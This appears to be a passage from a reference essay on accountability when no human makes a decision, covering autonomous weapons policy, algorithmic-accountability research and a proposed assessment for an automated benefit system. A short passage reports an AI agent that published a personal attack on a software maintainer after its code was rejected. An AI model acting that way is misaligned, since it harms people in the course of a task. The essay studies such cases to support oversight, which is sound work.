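The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework organises these controls into a grid. Its rows are three layers:

- the technical layer, which covers the weapon and its software;
- the socio-technical layer, in which people work with the weapon;
- the governance layer, in which institutions oversee both.

The framework is a grid of nine boxes, with the technical, socio-technical and governance layers as rows and the periods before, during and after deployment as columns. It uses Bovens's definition of accountability and links each layer to an accountability gap. In the technical gap, nobody can explain why the weapon behaved as it did. In the socio-technical gap, its users cannot supervise it well enough to account for what it does. In the governance gap, no institution is in a position to demand an explanation.

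Filling in the framework's grid with existing Dutch military controls showed that most of the weaknesses occur during deployment. Before a mission, the controls can limit the area, duration and weapons. Afterwards, a battle damage assessment checks what the weapon destroyed, the unit writes an after-action report, and a wider review can examine the whole mission. But during the mission, no independent institution oversees the weapon, and it is uncertain how well an operator could supervise or stop something so fast and complex.

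No independent institution monitors autonomous weapons during a battle, but none monitors artillery crews either, so autonomy did not create that gap. An artillery crew can still hold fire if a school bus appears, whereas nobody can make a drone hold fire once the enemy has jammed its radio link. The lack of independent oversight therefore matters more when there is also little human control during the attack.

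In *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis from Radboud University, Schipper (2025) examined whether the framework would help the Royal Netherlands Army. The thesis draws on three policy documents and eleven semi-structured interviews with people in operational, legal and technical roles. Schipper found that the law of war and clear lines of responsibility were deeply embedded in the army's culture, but that autonomous weapons exposed weaknesses before, during and after their use.

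Legal review is the weak point before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Schipper concluded that robust advance review has limited feasibility for autonomous weapons. This is plausible for the drones because their ability to tell trucks apart depends heavily on which trucks are in the area, whereas lawyers can review a rifle without knowing much about local traffic. Reviewers could partly address this by approving the weapon only for places that resemble the test site.

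During use, commanders would be delegating authority to a weapon that cannot reliably meet the law's requirements. Accountability then weakens in the review after use, because an after-action report normally relies on what soldiers saw and why they fired, and no soldier has that information about the strike on the flour truck. The drone destroyed its records when it hit the truck, unless it had already sent them back, and the army bought it specifically to work without a radio link. A battle damage assessment could confirm that a truck had burned, but not why the software classified it as a military truck.

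Schipper considers the framework useful for finding such gaps but weak as a guide to fixing them. He therefore added the Glassbox Framework, which turns abstract norms into behaviour that people can observe and audit. An army could use it to check that a drone never left its permitted area. It is less helpful for norms such as proportionality, where someone has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

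The thesis does not show how the framework would perform in combat. Interviews with eleven people can identify problems that a framework's designers missed, but they can't show how common those problems are. A larger sample would not replace trials with actual weapons.

### Meaningful control or accountable authorisation

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Most versions would require a person to understand the weapon well enough to anticipate its effects, and to limit where, when and against what it operates. Some also require the person to be able to stop it. A well-known philosophical account adds that the weapon must respond to the reasons its users would consider morally important, such as the presence of a school bus.

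In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, told diplomats in Geneva that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. One reason to agree is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s warning, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), that users will probably not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. A user who could neither foresee nor influence a strike could tell a court little more than that the weapon acted unexpectedly.

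The alternative is to require accountable authorisation, in which a named person decides to deploy the weapon and answers for that decision. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, "human judgment" over the use of force in American policy means that a person assesses the surroundings and decides how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Türkiye took a similar position in the Geneva talks, where, according to a United Nations transcript, its delegation did not want references to control to require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

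Supporters of this approach can point out that approving each target may achieve little. In Douer and Meyer's weapon calculation, the operator had a very small share despite making every final decision. A signed order naming a road and a two-hour period might be better evidence of what someone considered than 100 quick approvals.

Accountability does not seem to require meaningful control, since an inquiry can ask the commander why the drones went to a busy road even if the commander could not control which truck they hit. Control matters more for deciding how much blame the commander deserves and whether the army should use the weapon at all.

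However, an authorisation can be so broad that it explains almost nothing. A commander who authorises attacks on one road for two hours has to consider the trucks likely to use it, but can't seriously do so for a whole province over a month. The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest, since under Directive 3000.09 a weapon should also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. They mainly disagree about how precisely the person who authorises a weapon must be able to predict its effects, and whether a treaty should specify this.

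### Directive 3000.09 in late 2026

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. For most of them, Directive 3000.09 requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before the military fields the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved. If the officials had approved the drones only for the desert, the decision to use them near towns should have gone back to those officials.

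One exemption from this review covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. If 20 hostile drones arrived within a minute, the supervisor would have three seconds for each. The exemption therefore relies partly on supervision when supervisors have the least time. It may still be sensible, since hesitating could kill the people on the base and the targets are machines.

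The directive sorts weapons into classes according to whether an operator selects the targets and whether one supervises the weapon, and the class determines who must approve it. Much like the legal thresholds for automated decisions about benefits or loans, it does not weigh how much the system influences a decision. But it also requires tests, legal reviews and named approvals for weapons that attack without anyone approving the target, so an assessor has more to examine than under Article 22 of the GDPR.

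Officials have not described the policy consistently. In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service explicitly rejects that reading of the directive's phrase "human judgment". The Pentagon also said that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That is correct but does not settle whether the operator, the commander or the officials who approved the weapon should explain a particular strike.

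On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the memorandum also required annual reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hasty revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

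Other American documents differ on the role humans should play. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine, which envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told reporters that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Without a rule on who keeps which records, that requirement could do little more than identify someone to blame.

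Choices made before launch do not always seem to get the attention the rules assume. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, if nobody had monitored the drones, the army might not have learned that they made more mistakes near towns.

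Approvals are also getting faster. In September, Hegseth told the department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If approvals need no explanation, investigators will find it easier to learn why an official rejected a request than why another approved one.

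A supplier that objects may have limited influence. In February 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The company lost government work, but the order did not prevent the Pentagon from buying a similar model elsewhere. An assessor might therefore conclude that a supplier's refusal would have changed little.

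Responsibility within the military may soon become more concentrated. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported plans to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by October 2027. That could make it easier to identify who should answer for a requirement or a purchase, but it might also leave fewer people able to object.

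### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has done most of the drafting. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks.

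One draft stated that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, and referred to a chain of human command and control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). It also proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep provisions that would make the weapons predictable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) supported the definition and the proposed prohibitions in a July draft.

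These provisions also give no way to weigh an algorithm's influence. The definition is another threshold, and "context appropriate" leaves each army to decide how much control a situation needs. Traceability would help an assessor most, since a traceable drone would have sent back a record of why it classified the flour truck as military. If that requirement were vague, a country could comply by keeping records it never shows anyone. Türkiye also stated that it did not understand the references to control and judgement as creating new legal standards.

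The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed the text. The text left open whether the eventual rules would be binding, and governments took up that question at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November.

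That conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a compromise. Governments gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and the convention's consensus rule lets a single country block a decision. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. In October, a call for negotiations had won the support of 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

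Until countries agree on more specific rules, autonomous weapons fall under the existing law of war. Under that law, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm and take feasible precautions, but they do not have to publish who authorised a particular drone deployment.

### Findings about actual use

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. The best-known official report comes from a UN panel of experts on Libya. In March 2021, the panel described attacks on retreating forces in 2020 and named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone among the weapons involved. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself in any specific attack, or whom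 it had hit. The report is therefore good evidence that such drones had reached a battlefield, though only weak evidence of how soldiers used them.

In March 2003 the operators of an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising missiles were too broad, that the rules of engagement had weaknesses, and that the operators had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed too.

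The board traced the deaths to designers, commanders and trainers without calculating the system's influence on the operators. Most of the factors it identified would still have existed if the battery had fired automatically, so a similar inquiry could examine them after a fully autonomous strike. It would have more trouble replacing the operators' accounts of what they had seen on their screens and why they believed it.

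## Why existing frameworks leave out decisions with no human decision-maker

The Patriot inquiry and the courts in the benefit cases did their work without a method for weighing the algorithm's influence. A few measures of influence do cover decisions that no human makes, but most of them come from outside the research usually labelled "algorithmic accountability".

### What the reviews cover

Of the literature reviews published since 2020, Wieringa's comes closest to raising the problem. Wieringa names systems with a human out of the loop and recommends that an account of an algorithm include how much humans were involved. An assessor who followed this advice would record that nobody reviewed the benefit suspensions, but would not learn what to do next.

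*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) sorts later research into 13 dimensions, such as who is accountable, to whom, and what sanctions may follow. The degree of automation is not one of them. The closest dimension is "algorithmic actors", which covers proposals to hold the system itself accountable. The paper concludes that, because the law does not treat an algorithm as a person, accountability generally falls back on the people and organisations that created the system or influenced its behaviour.

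*Algorithmic Accountability in Public Administration* (Toledo) found five themes: transparency, explainability, human oversight, ethical governance and public trust. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for conditions under which nobody can be held accountable.

| Review | Search | Works covered | Full automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wieringa | Web of Science and Scopus, English articles from 2008 to 2018 | 242, of which 93 are core | Named as one of three levels of human involvement |
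| Nguyen and colleagues (2024) | Five databases, for AI and words beginning "accountab" | 67 of 880 results | No separate dimension |
| Toledo | Major academic databases | 45 | Not among the five themes |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2026) | Scopus, for AI or algorithms and words beginning "unaccountab" | 15, plus 27 expert interviews | Covered through conditions such as systems too fast to supervise |

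The 2026 study turned its conditions into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on the maintainer of a programming library after the agent's proposed code was rejected, and nobody could identify its operator for over a week. The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions, but that count doesn't show how to divide responsibility between the operator and the software's developers. They also argue that in some arrangements no effort can achieve accountability unless the arrangement changes. This is nearly true by definition, since any effort that worked would presumably count as changing the arrangement. For example, requiring operators to register their agents might have solved much of the problem.

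Searches like these can't prove that no suitable framework exists. Douer and Meyer's papers and most of the work on counterfactual measures have "responsibility" or "blame" in their titles, so a search for "accountab" would find them only if that stem appeared in the abstract or keywords. *Artificial Intelligence Harm and Accountability by Businesses* describes another Scopus search, which combined terms for AI, harm or risk, accountability and companies, but included none for automation. Articles may also discuss full automation even if a reviewer did not make it a theme.

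### Frameworks that do cover the case

*Who is Responsible?* (2024) presents a "degree of responsibility" that compares agents by what would have happened if each had acted differently. The paper tests it in a driving simulator on three safety violations from US government records. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) proposes another measure for agents that move around each other, based on how much one agent limits the actions available to the others. Neither measure needs a human to approve each action, and nor does Mu and Najib's calculation for two self-driving cars.

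Methods that divide responsibility among agents would be less useful for a benefit system that acts alone, because the software would get all the responsibility if it were the only agent in the calculation. Hu and colleagues' tensor and Mukherjee and Chang's graph are closer to what an assessor needs, because they weigh the people and organisations behind a system. However, nobody has shown that different assessors would reach similar weights.

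Other frameworks identify the people involved without weighing their influence. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) observe that autonomy removes a layer of human risk management. They map who was responsible for which occurrence, along with the tasks and resources involved. One of their examples is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The car's safety driver did not look at the road until about a second before the impact, so for most of the approach nobody was judging what the car did. A map of roles can show what the company was supposed to do about such lapses, which helps avoid putting all the blame on the driver. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) offers a similar notation for drawing these relations.

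*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) uses a table from project management that marks each party as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. In the benefit case, the contractor might be responsible for the model and the official accountable for its use. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets three tests for a cyber operation that an AI system starts: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. An investigator might establish the first without the other two. The tests help find the right people, but they don't show whether the commander contributed more than the unit that configured the system.

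*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines how software agents could take part in accountability processes. An agent that could report why it acted would be useful to a court, but under Bovens's definition of accountability, somebody would still have to face the consequences.

The gap is therefore partial. Existing frameworks lack an accepted and tested way to weigh the earlier choices that led to a decision no human made.

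### Policies that expect a human decision

The best-documented explanation is that lawmakers have often wanted a person to make or check the final decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents: 23 proposed or passed laws, 8 pieces of policy guidance, and 10 documents about controversial American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

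Green selected documents that discuss how humans use or oversee algorithms, so the survey can't show what proportion of all AI policies require a human. The first 20 documents also address full automation directly, but they largely treat it as something to prohibit or correct, and 12 of them give people a right to human intervention after the decision. Lawmakers who respond to full automation by adding a human have little reason to work out how to divide responsibility when no human is involved.

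Green found that most research contradicts the assumption that people can provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges override risk assessments, they frequently do so to detain people the tool recommended releasing.

Human oversight can also protect the people who chose a bad system. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If the system had ordered arrests by itself, the chief would have had no detective to blame, and people might have asked sooner why the department used it.

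According to Green, a human already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public uses of algorithms, particularly in criminal justice and child welfare. This may have made full automation seem less urgent to researchers, although it was already common elsewhere, as in Dutch child benefit. The habit of looking for a human decision-maker is also older than the policies. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) points out that administrative accountability traditionally relies on people making specific decisions for which others can hold them to account.

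The claim that researchers followed lawmakers and agencies is an inference from Green's survey, which documents only what lawmakers and agencies wrote. It is plausible for legal scholars at least, since Nguyen and colleagues found in 2024 that many legal studies analyse and compare existing rules.

### Research on the people who use the systems

Much research on human oversight examines whether users rely too heavily on a system's advice, a tendency known as automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change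 their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Military training may explain the difference, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience with AI.

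Neither figure could be calculated under full automation, because the experiment measures how often people change their minds, and a system that identified aircraft by itself would have no user. Kahn and colleagues recognise that errors could also come from standing procedures that tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. They attribute such errors to senior levels of the organisation, not the operator, and suggest studying them in future research. Senior staff would still decide how far to trust an algorithm if there were no operator.

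*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes decision support as a central military use of AI, and Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, says the literature on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes work on algorithmic accountability as usually focused on understanding machine-learning algorithms. Either focus leaves less attention for the official who authorised the system. These are scholars' impressions of their fields, though, and none of them counted how many studies examine AI-supported decisions and how many examine fully automated ones.

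### Measures that stop at zero

In Douer and Meyer's measure, the human share falls to zero under full automation, and both they and Chiodo and colleagues exclude such cases. Their papers show the limits of these particular methods, but it is less clear that those limits discouraged other researchers, because counterfactual measures still work without a human reviewer. The drop to zero probably explains why research on human-machine teamwork stops short of full automation, but it can't explain why other fields haven't studied these cases.

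### Fields that seldom meet

Lawyers know who had a duty, public administration scholars know how agencies divide their work, and computer scientists can calculate what would have happened otherwise. Assessing the benefit system requires all three kinds of expertise, and assessing a weapon also requires military ethics. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues described research on AI accountability as highly scattered across disciplines, with computer scientists building technical frameworks while lawyers compared regulations. They also cite an earlier review in which almost half of the papers used the word "accountability" without defining it.

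*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a review of 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025, notes that researchers have mostly examined automated decisions within single areas of government. People who study policing may therefore take a long time to learn lessons from unemployment insurance.

The reviews document that the research is scattered in general, but the claim that law, public administration, causal modelling and military ethics rarely use each other's work is partly an inference. Counting citations between these fields would be a fairly easy way to test it. There are exceptions. The 2023 paper on feasible actions cites at least three of the relevant literatures: Chockler and Halpern, Douer and Meyer, and work on meaningful human control.

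### Secrecy

Companies and armed forces often keep their systems secret, which makes it hard to find out who chose a threshold or what the tests showed. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found repeated statements in the literature and interviews that commercial secrecy makes AI systems more opaque. One computer scientist told them that even what a company uses AI for could almost be a trade secret. They required at least three passages before recording a link such as the one between secrecy and opacity, so the finding rests on more than one person's complaint, but it does not measure how much research secrecy has prevented.

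Secrecy also affects systems that only advise people, so it can't by itself explain why fully automated decisions would receive less attention. Some of the best evidence about any public algorithm comes from Robodebt and MiDAS, which both made decisions without human review. Some governments are also more open. The OECD notes that a 1978 French law lets citizens request administrative documents, including source code. Secrecy better explains the lack of testing than the lack of a method, since a researcher can develop a formula using invented cases.

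### Is it the wrong question?

A critic could accept all these explanations and still deny that the frameworks leave out anything important. When no human takes part in a decision, the algorithm's influence on it is total by definition. On this view, researchers have sensibly left out a number that would always be 1, and an assessor should ask about people instead.

*Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) defines answerability as a continuous chain of human responsibility across the whole project, in which competent people explain both the decisions and how the system reached them. Wieringa notes that someone has to specify an algorithm's parameters and uses, and suggests mapping when people made these choices.

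Ordinary judgements support this view. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which people held the occupants of fully automated vehicles partly responsible for crashes, although the occupants had no direct control. One reason was that participants expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. It seems unfair to expect this of a passenger, but it would be reasonable to expect it of an official who had read the test results.

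The critic is right about the individual case, but asking about people still requires weighing. A court may need to know how much the contractor, the agency and the official each contributed to the additional mistakes before deciding who should pay.

Comparing the algorithm with another way of deciding also makes its influence measurable again. Suppose a simple income rule would have given the same result as the model in 9,500 of the 10,000 monthly cases. Choosing the model then changed the outcome for 500 people, even though software would have made every decision either way. If the agency kept its records, it could find those 500 people and check whether they fared better or worse under the model than they would have under the rule.

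## How an accountability assessment could be adapted

An assessor who wants to question people about a fully automated decision has to know which people, about what, and how hard to press them. Published work contains most of the components for this. The following combination is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Confirm that no person judges the individual case.
2. Grade the decision's impact, reversibility and scale.
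3. List the upstream choices and who made each one.
4. Judge each choice by its effect, what its maker knew, and the maker's power to change or stop the system.
5. Name the forum and the remedy.
6. Set the conditions for suspending the system.

### Confirming that nobody judges the case

The Finnish Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* defines the term to cover decisions that take effect without a human reviewing and approving them. Finland's patent and registration office, PRH, explains that the Finnish rules do not cover software that only drafts a decision for an officer.

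An officer can handle a file without judging it. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. After a change in the law, officials had to consider a person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling payments. Information Age's *Not lawful* reports that the system still cancelled payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and that the officers didn't consider the person's circumstances. The system cancelled the benefits of 1,009 people.

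The assessor should therefore ask whether anyone considered the question that decides the outcome. In the benefit case, that question is whether the claimant still qualifies. Access logs for 200 suspensions would probably show whether anyone did. If no employee opened any of those files before the payments stopped, the decisions were fully automated. This is true even if the agency's staff chose the threshold, because under the rule that Allmendinger and colleagues use for incidents, only a review of each case counts.

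### Grading the decision

The assessor grades impact, difficulty of reversal and scale as low, medium or high. Impact is high because claimants lose their rent money. Difficulty of reversal is medium because the agency can repay everyone, but some claimants will already have lost their homes. If the system suspends payments to 5,000 people a month, scale is high.

The highest of these grades should determine how thorough the account has to be. Averaging them would rank a drone strike that kills one driver below the benefit system because the strike's scale is low. If all the grades are low, as they would be for software that renews library cards, the agency need only publish a short description.

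A high grade might also rule out full automation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies from Singapore in which an AI agent's actions are sorted by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is. The agent isn't allowed to take actions in the highest tier.

### Finding the choices and keeping the records

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that people have to set a goal before any machine-learning system can learn. The list of upstream choices can therefore start with what the agency asked the contractor to predict. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) provides a good checklist for the other choices. It calls a process reviewable if the organisation keeps records at every stage that let others examine the process.

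| Stage | Steps | Useful records in the benefit case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The contract, and minutes that show which thresholds the agency considered |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which years' cases the contractor used, and all its test results |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Each claimant's score, the threshold that day, and any appeal |
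| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What each audit found, who read it, and what they changed |

Cobbe and colleagues took this approach from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether a decision-maker followed a proper process rather than whether the result was right. A judge who doesn't understand how the model calculates a score can still ask why the contractor trained it on cases from before the income rules changed.

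The records have to be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They should also show what happened in practice, which may differ from what the manual describes. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because a forum can't find much in too many logs and the logs may expose private details about claimants. They also acknowledge that records are of little use unless somebody has the power to act on them.

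They distinguish managers, developers and users (the people who produce decisions with the system). The benefit system has no such users, so nobody can testify about what they saw on the screen, and the assessor depends more on what the managers and developers wrote down. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) criticises reviewability and similar approaches for treating technical systems largely as opaque components. Saved scores partly solve this problem because they let an assessor test other thresholds.

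Record-keeping also changes how people behave. *Accountability Capture*, which Cobbe and Singh co-wrote, uses its title phrase for the way organisations reshape their work to produce the records a forum wants. It reports a survey of 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems:

- 87% said their organisation recorded information about the system automatically.
- 58% said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of them thought the change was positive.
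- 22% said employees had changed their behaviour, and 23% said employees had pushed back or tried to evade the records.
- 47% said the records served to monitor or improve staff performance, compared with 31% for legal and regulatory compliance.

One respondent described people changing data in bulk to meet their targets, then changing it back after the audit. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages may not hold for benefits agencies. But even one such case is a good reason not to leave the only copy of the records with the organisation under review. The agency could send each month's scores and test results to the audit office, so that later changes would be easy to detect. The agency should also make sure that records about the threshold aren't used to rank helpline staff.

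### Effect, knowledge and power

Suppose the records show that the contractor trained the model on old cases and advertised an error rate of 4%, although its own tests showed 8%. The agency's policy director set the threshold at 70 after considering 75. The senior official authorised the system in January without asking for a test. The official saw the true error rate in June and kept the system running.

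Half of the 800 monthly mistakes are wrongful suspensions, and the other half are payments to people who no longer qualify. A counterfactual calculation might give these effects:

| Choice | Alternative | Fewer wrongful suspensions a month | Fewer mistakes of both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor's training data | Recent cases | 100 | 200 |
| Policy director's threshold of 70 | 75 | 250 | 150 |
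| Official's decision to run without review | Caseworkers decide | 300 | 300 |

The higher threshold would reduce wrongful suspensions by more than it would reduce total mistakes, because it would also let 100 more ineligible people keep their payments. The effects on wrongful suspensions add up to 650, more than the 400 that happened, because some of those suspensions could have been prevented in more than one way.

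Judging people only by their effect on the outcome would be unfair to someone who had no warning or no authority. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The paper notes that knowledge of risks often stays with suppliers, probably because of commercial confidentiality, so the assessor should grade both what people knew and what they could reasonably have found out.

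In this assessment, the effect of a choice is high if the alternative would have prevented more than half of the wrongful suspensions, and medium if it would have prevented between a tenth and a half. The overall grade for the choice is the lowest of its grades for effect, knowledge and power. A deputy who had to sign would get a low grade for power, and therefore a low overall grade, however many people the signature harmed. The deputy might still have to explain what happened, but the forum would have little reason to blame them.

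### Forum, remedy and suspension

The agency should name the forums before the system starts. A court can examine whether the suspensions were lawful, and a parliamentary committee can ask why the official accepted the error rate. The contractor may owe claimants nothing under its contract, so the agency needs the right to audit the contractor and pass the results to the court.

A claimant shouldn't have to wait while these parties argue. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act provides for an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", and *Embodied AI* (2025) suggests clearly defining a similar responsible body for fully automated robots. In the benefit case, the agency could be that body. It would restore the payments, compensate claimants for losses such as eviction costs, and look for others affected by the same error. It would then recover money from the contractor if it could.

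The Australian cancellations show why the conditions for suspending a system need to be detailed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that the cancellations were unlawful and that the agencies had not made sure their systems followed the amended law. Quality checks missed the problem for more than two years, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The head of the department paused cancellations in July 2024. A formal pause under another provision followed that September, but the Ombudsman recorded 45 automated cancellations after it. The welfare council ACOSS pointed out in 2025 that cancellations had mostly stopped, but the system was still suspending payments to hundreds of thousands of people each quarter.

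An agency should specify which automated actions a shutdown would stop, who can stop them, and how to check that they have stopped. A change in the law or the software should trigger a new test, as should a bad monthly sample. If 8% of suspensions are wrong and caseworkers independently redo 200 of them each month, they will find about 16 mistakes on average. A rule that stops the system at 24 or more mistakes would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months and catch a doubling of the error rate about 95% of the time. The rule detects only increases in the error rate, so the agency still has to justify the 8%.

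Restarting a suspended system also needs a condition. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that the Australian department agreed not to resume cancellations until it had fixed the errors. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) describes a legal review and an independent review of the IT system. The benefits agency could require both and have the official sign the decision to restart.

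The completed assessment for the benefit system looks like this:

| Part | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Human judgement | None: nobody opened any of the 200 sampled files before payments stopped |
| The decision | Impact high, difficulty of reversal medium, scale high. Overall high |
| Contractor's training data | Effect medium, knowledge high, power medium (it could retrain the model but not stop payments). Overall medium |
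| Policy director's threshold | Effect high, knowledge medium (the director never asked how many eligible people each option would affect), power high. Overall medium |
| Official's authorisation in January | Effect high, knowledge medium (a test would have shown the 8%), power high. Overall medium |
| Official's decision in June to continue | Effect high, knowledge high, power high. Overall high |
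| Forum | A court and a parliamentary committee for the agency, and an audit for the contractor |
| Remedy | The agency restores payments, compensates claimants and searches for similar cases |
| Suspension | Suspensions stop after 24 mistakes in a sample of 200, or after an untested change in the law or software. The official can restart them after both reviews |

The forum should start with the decision in June, the only choice with a high overall grade.

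### Binding an agent to an official

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed a more automated version of some of these controls. A registry would link each AI agent to an identified legal person, and a machine-readable mandate would state what the agent may do and who is responsible for it. Before every action, a separate program would check the mandate and then allow the action, deny it, forward it to a central service that holds more information, or escalate it to the responsible person. They describe this as judgement written in advance.

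In the benefit case, the mandate could deny any suspension without a warning letter and escalate to a person any suspension where the employer's wage figure differed from the claimant's. If 5% of suspensions met the second condition, people would have to judge 250 cases a month, and those cases would no longer be fully automated. The other 4,750 would still depend on whether the official had thought of the right rules.

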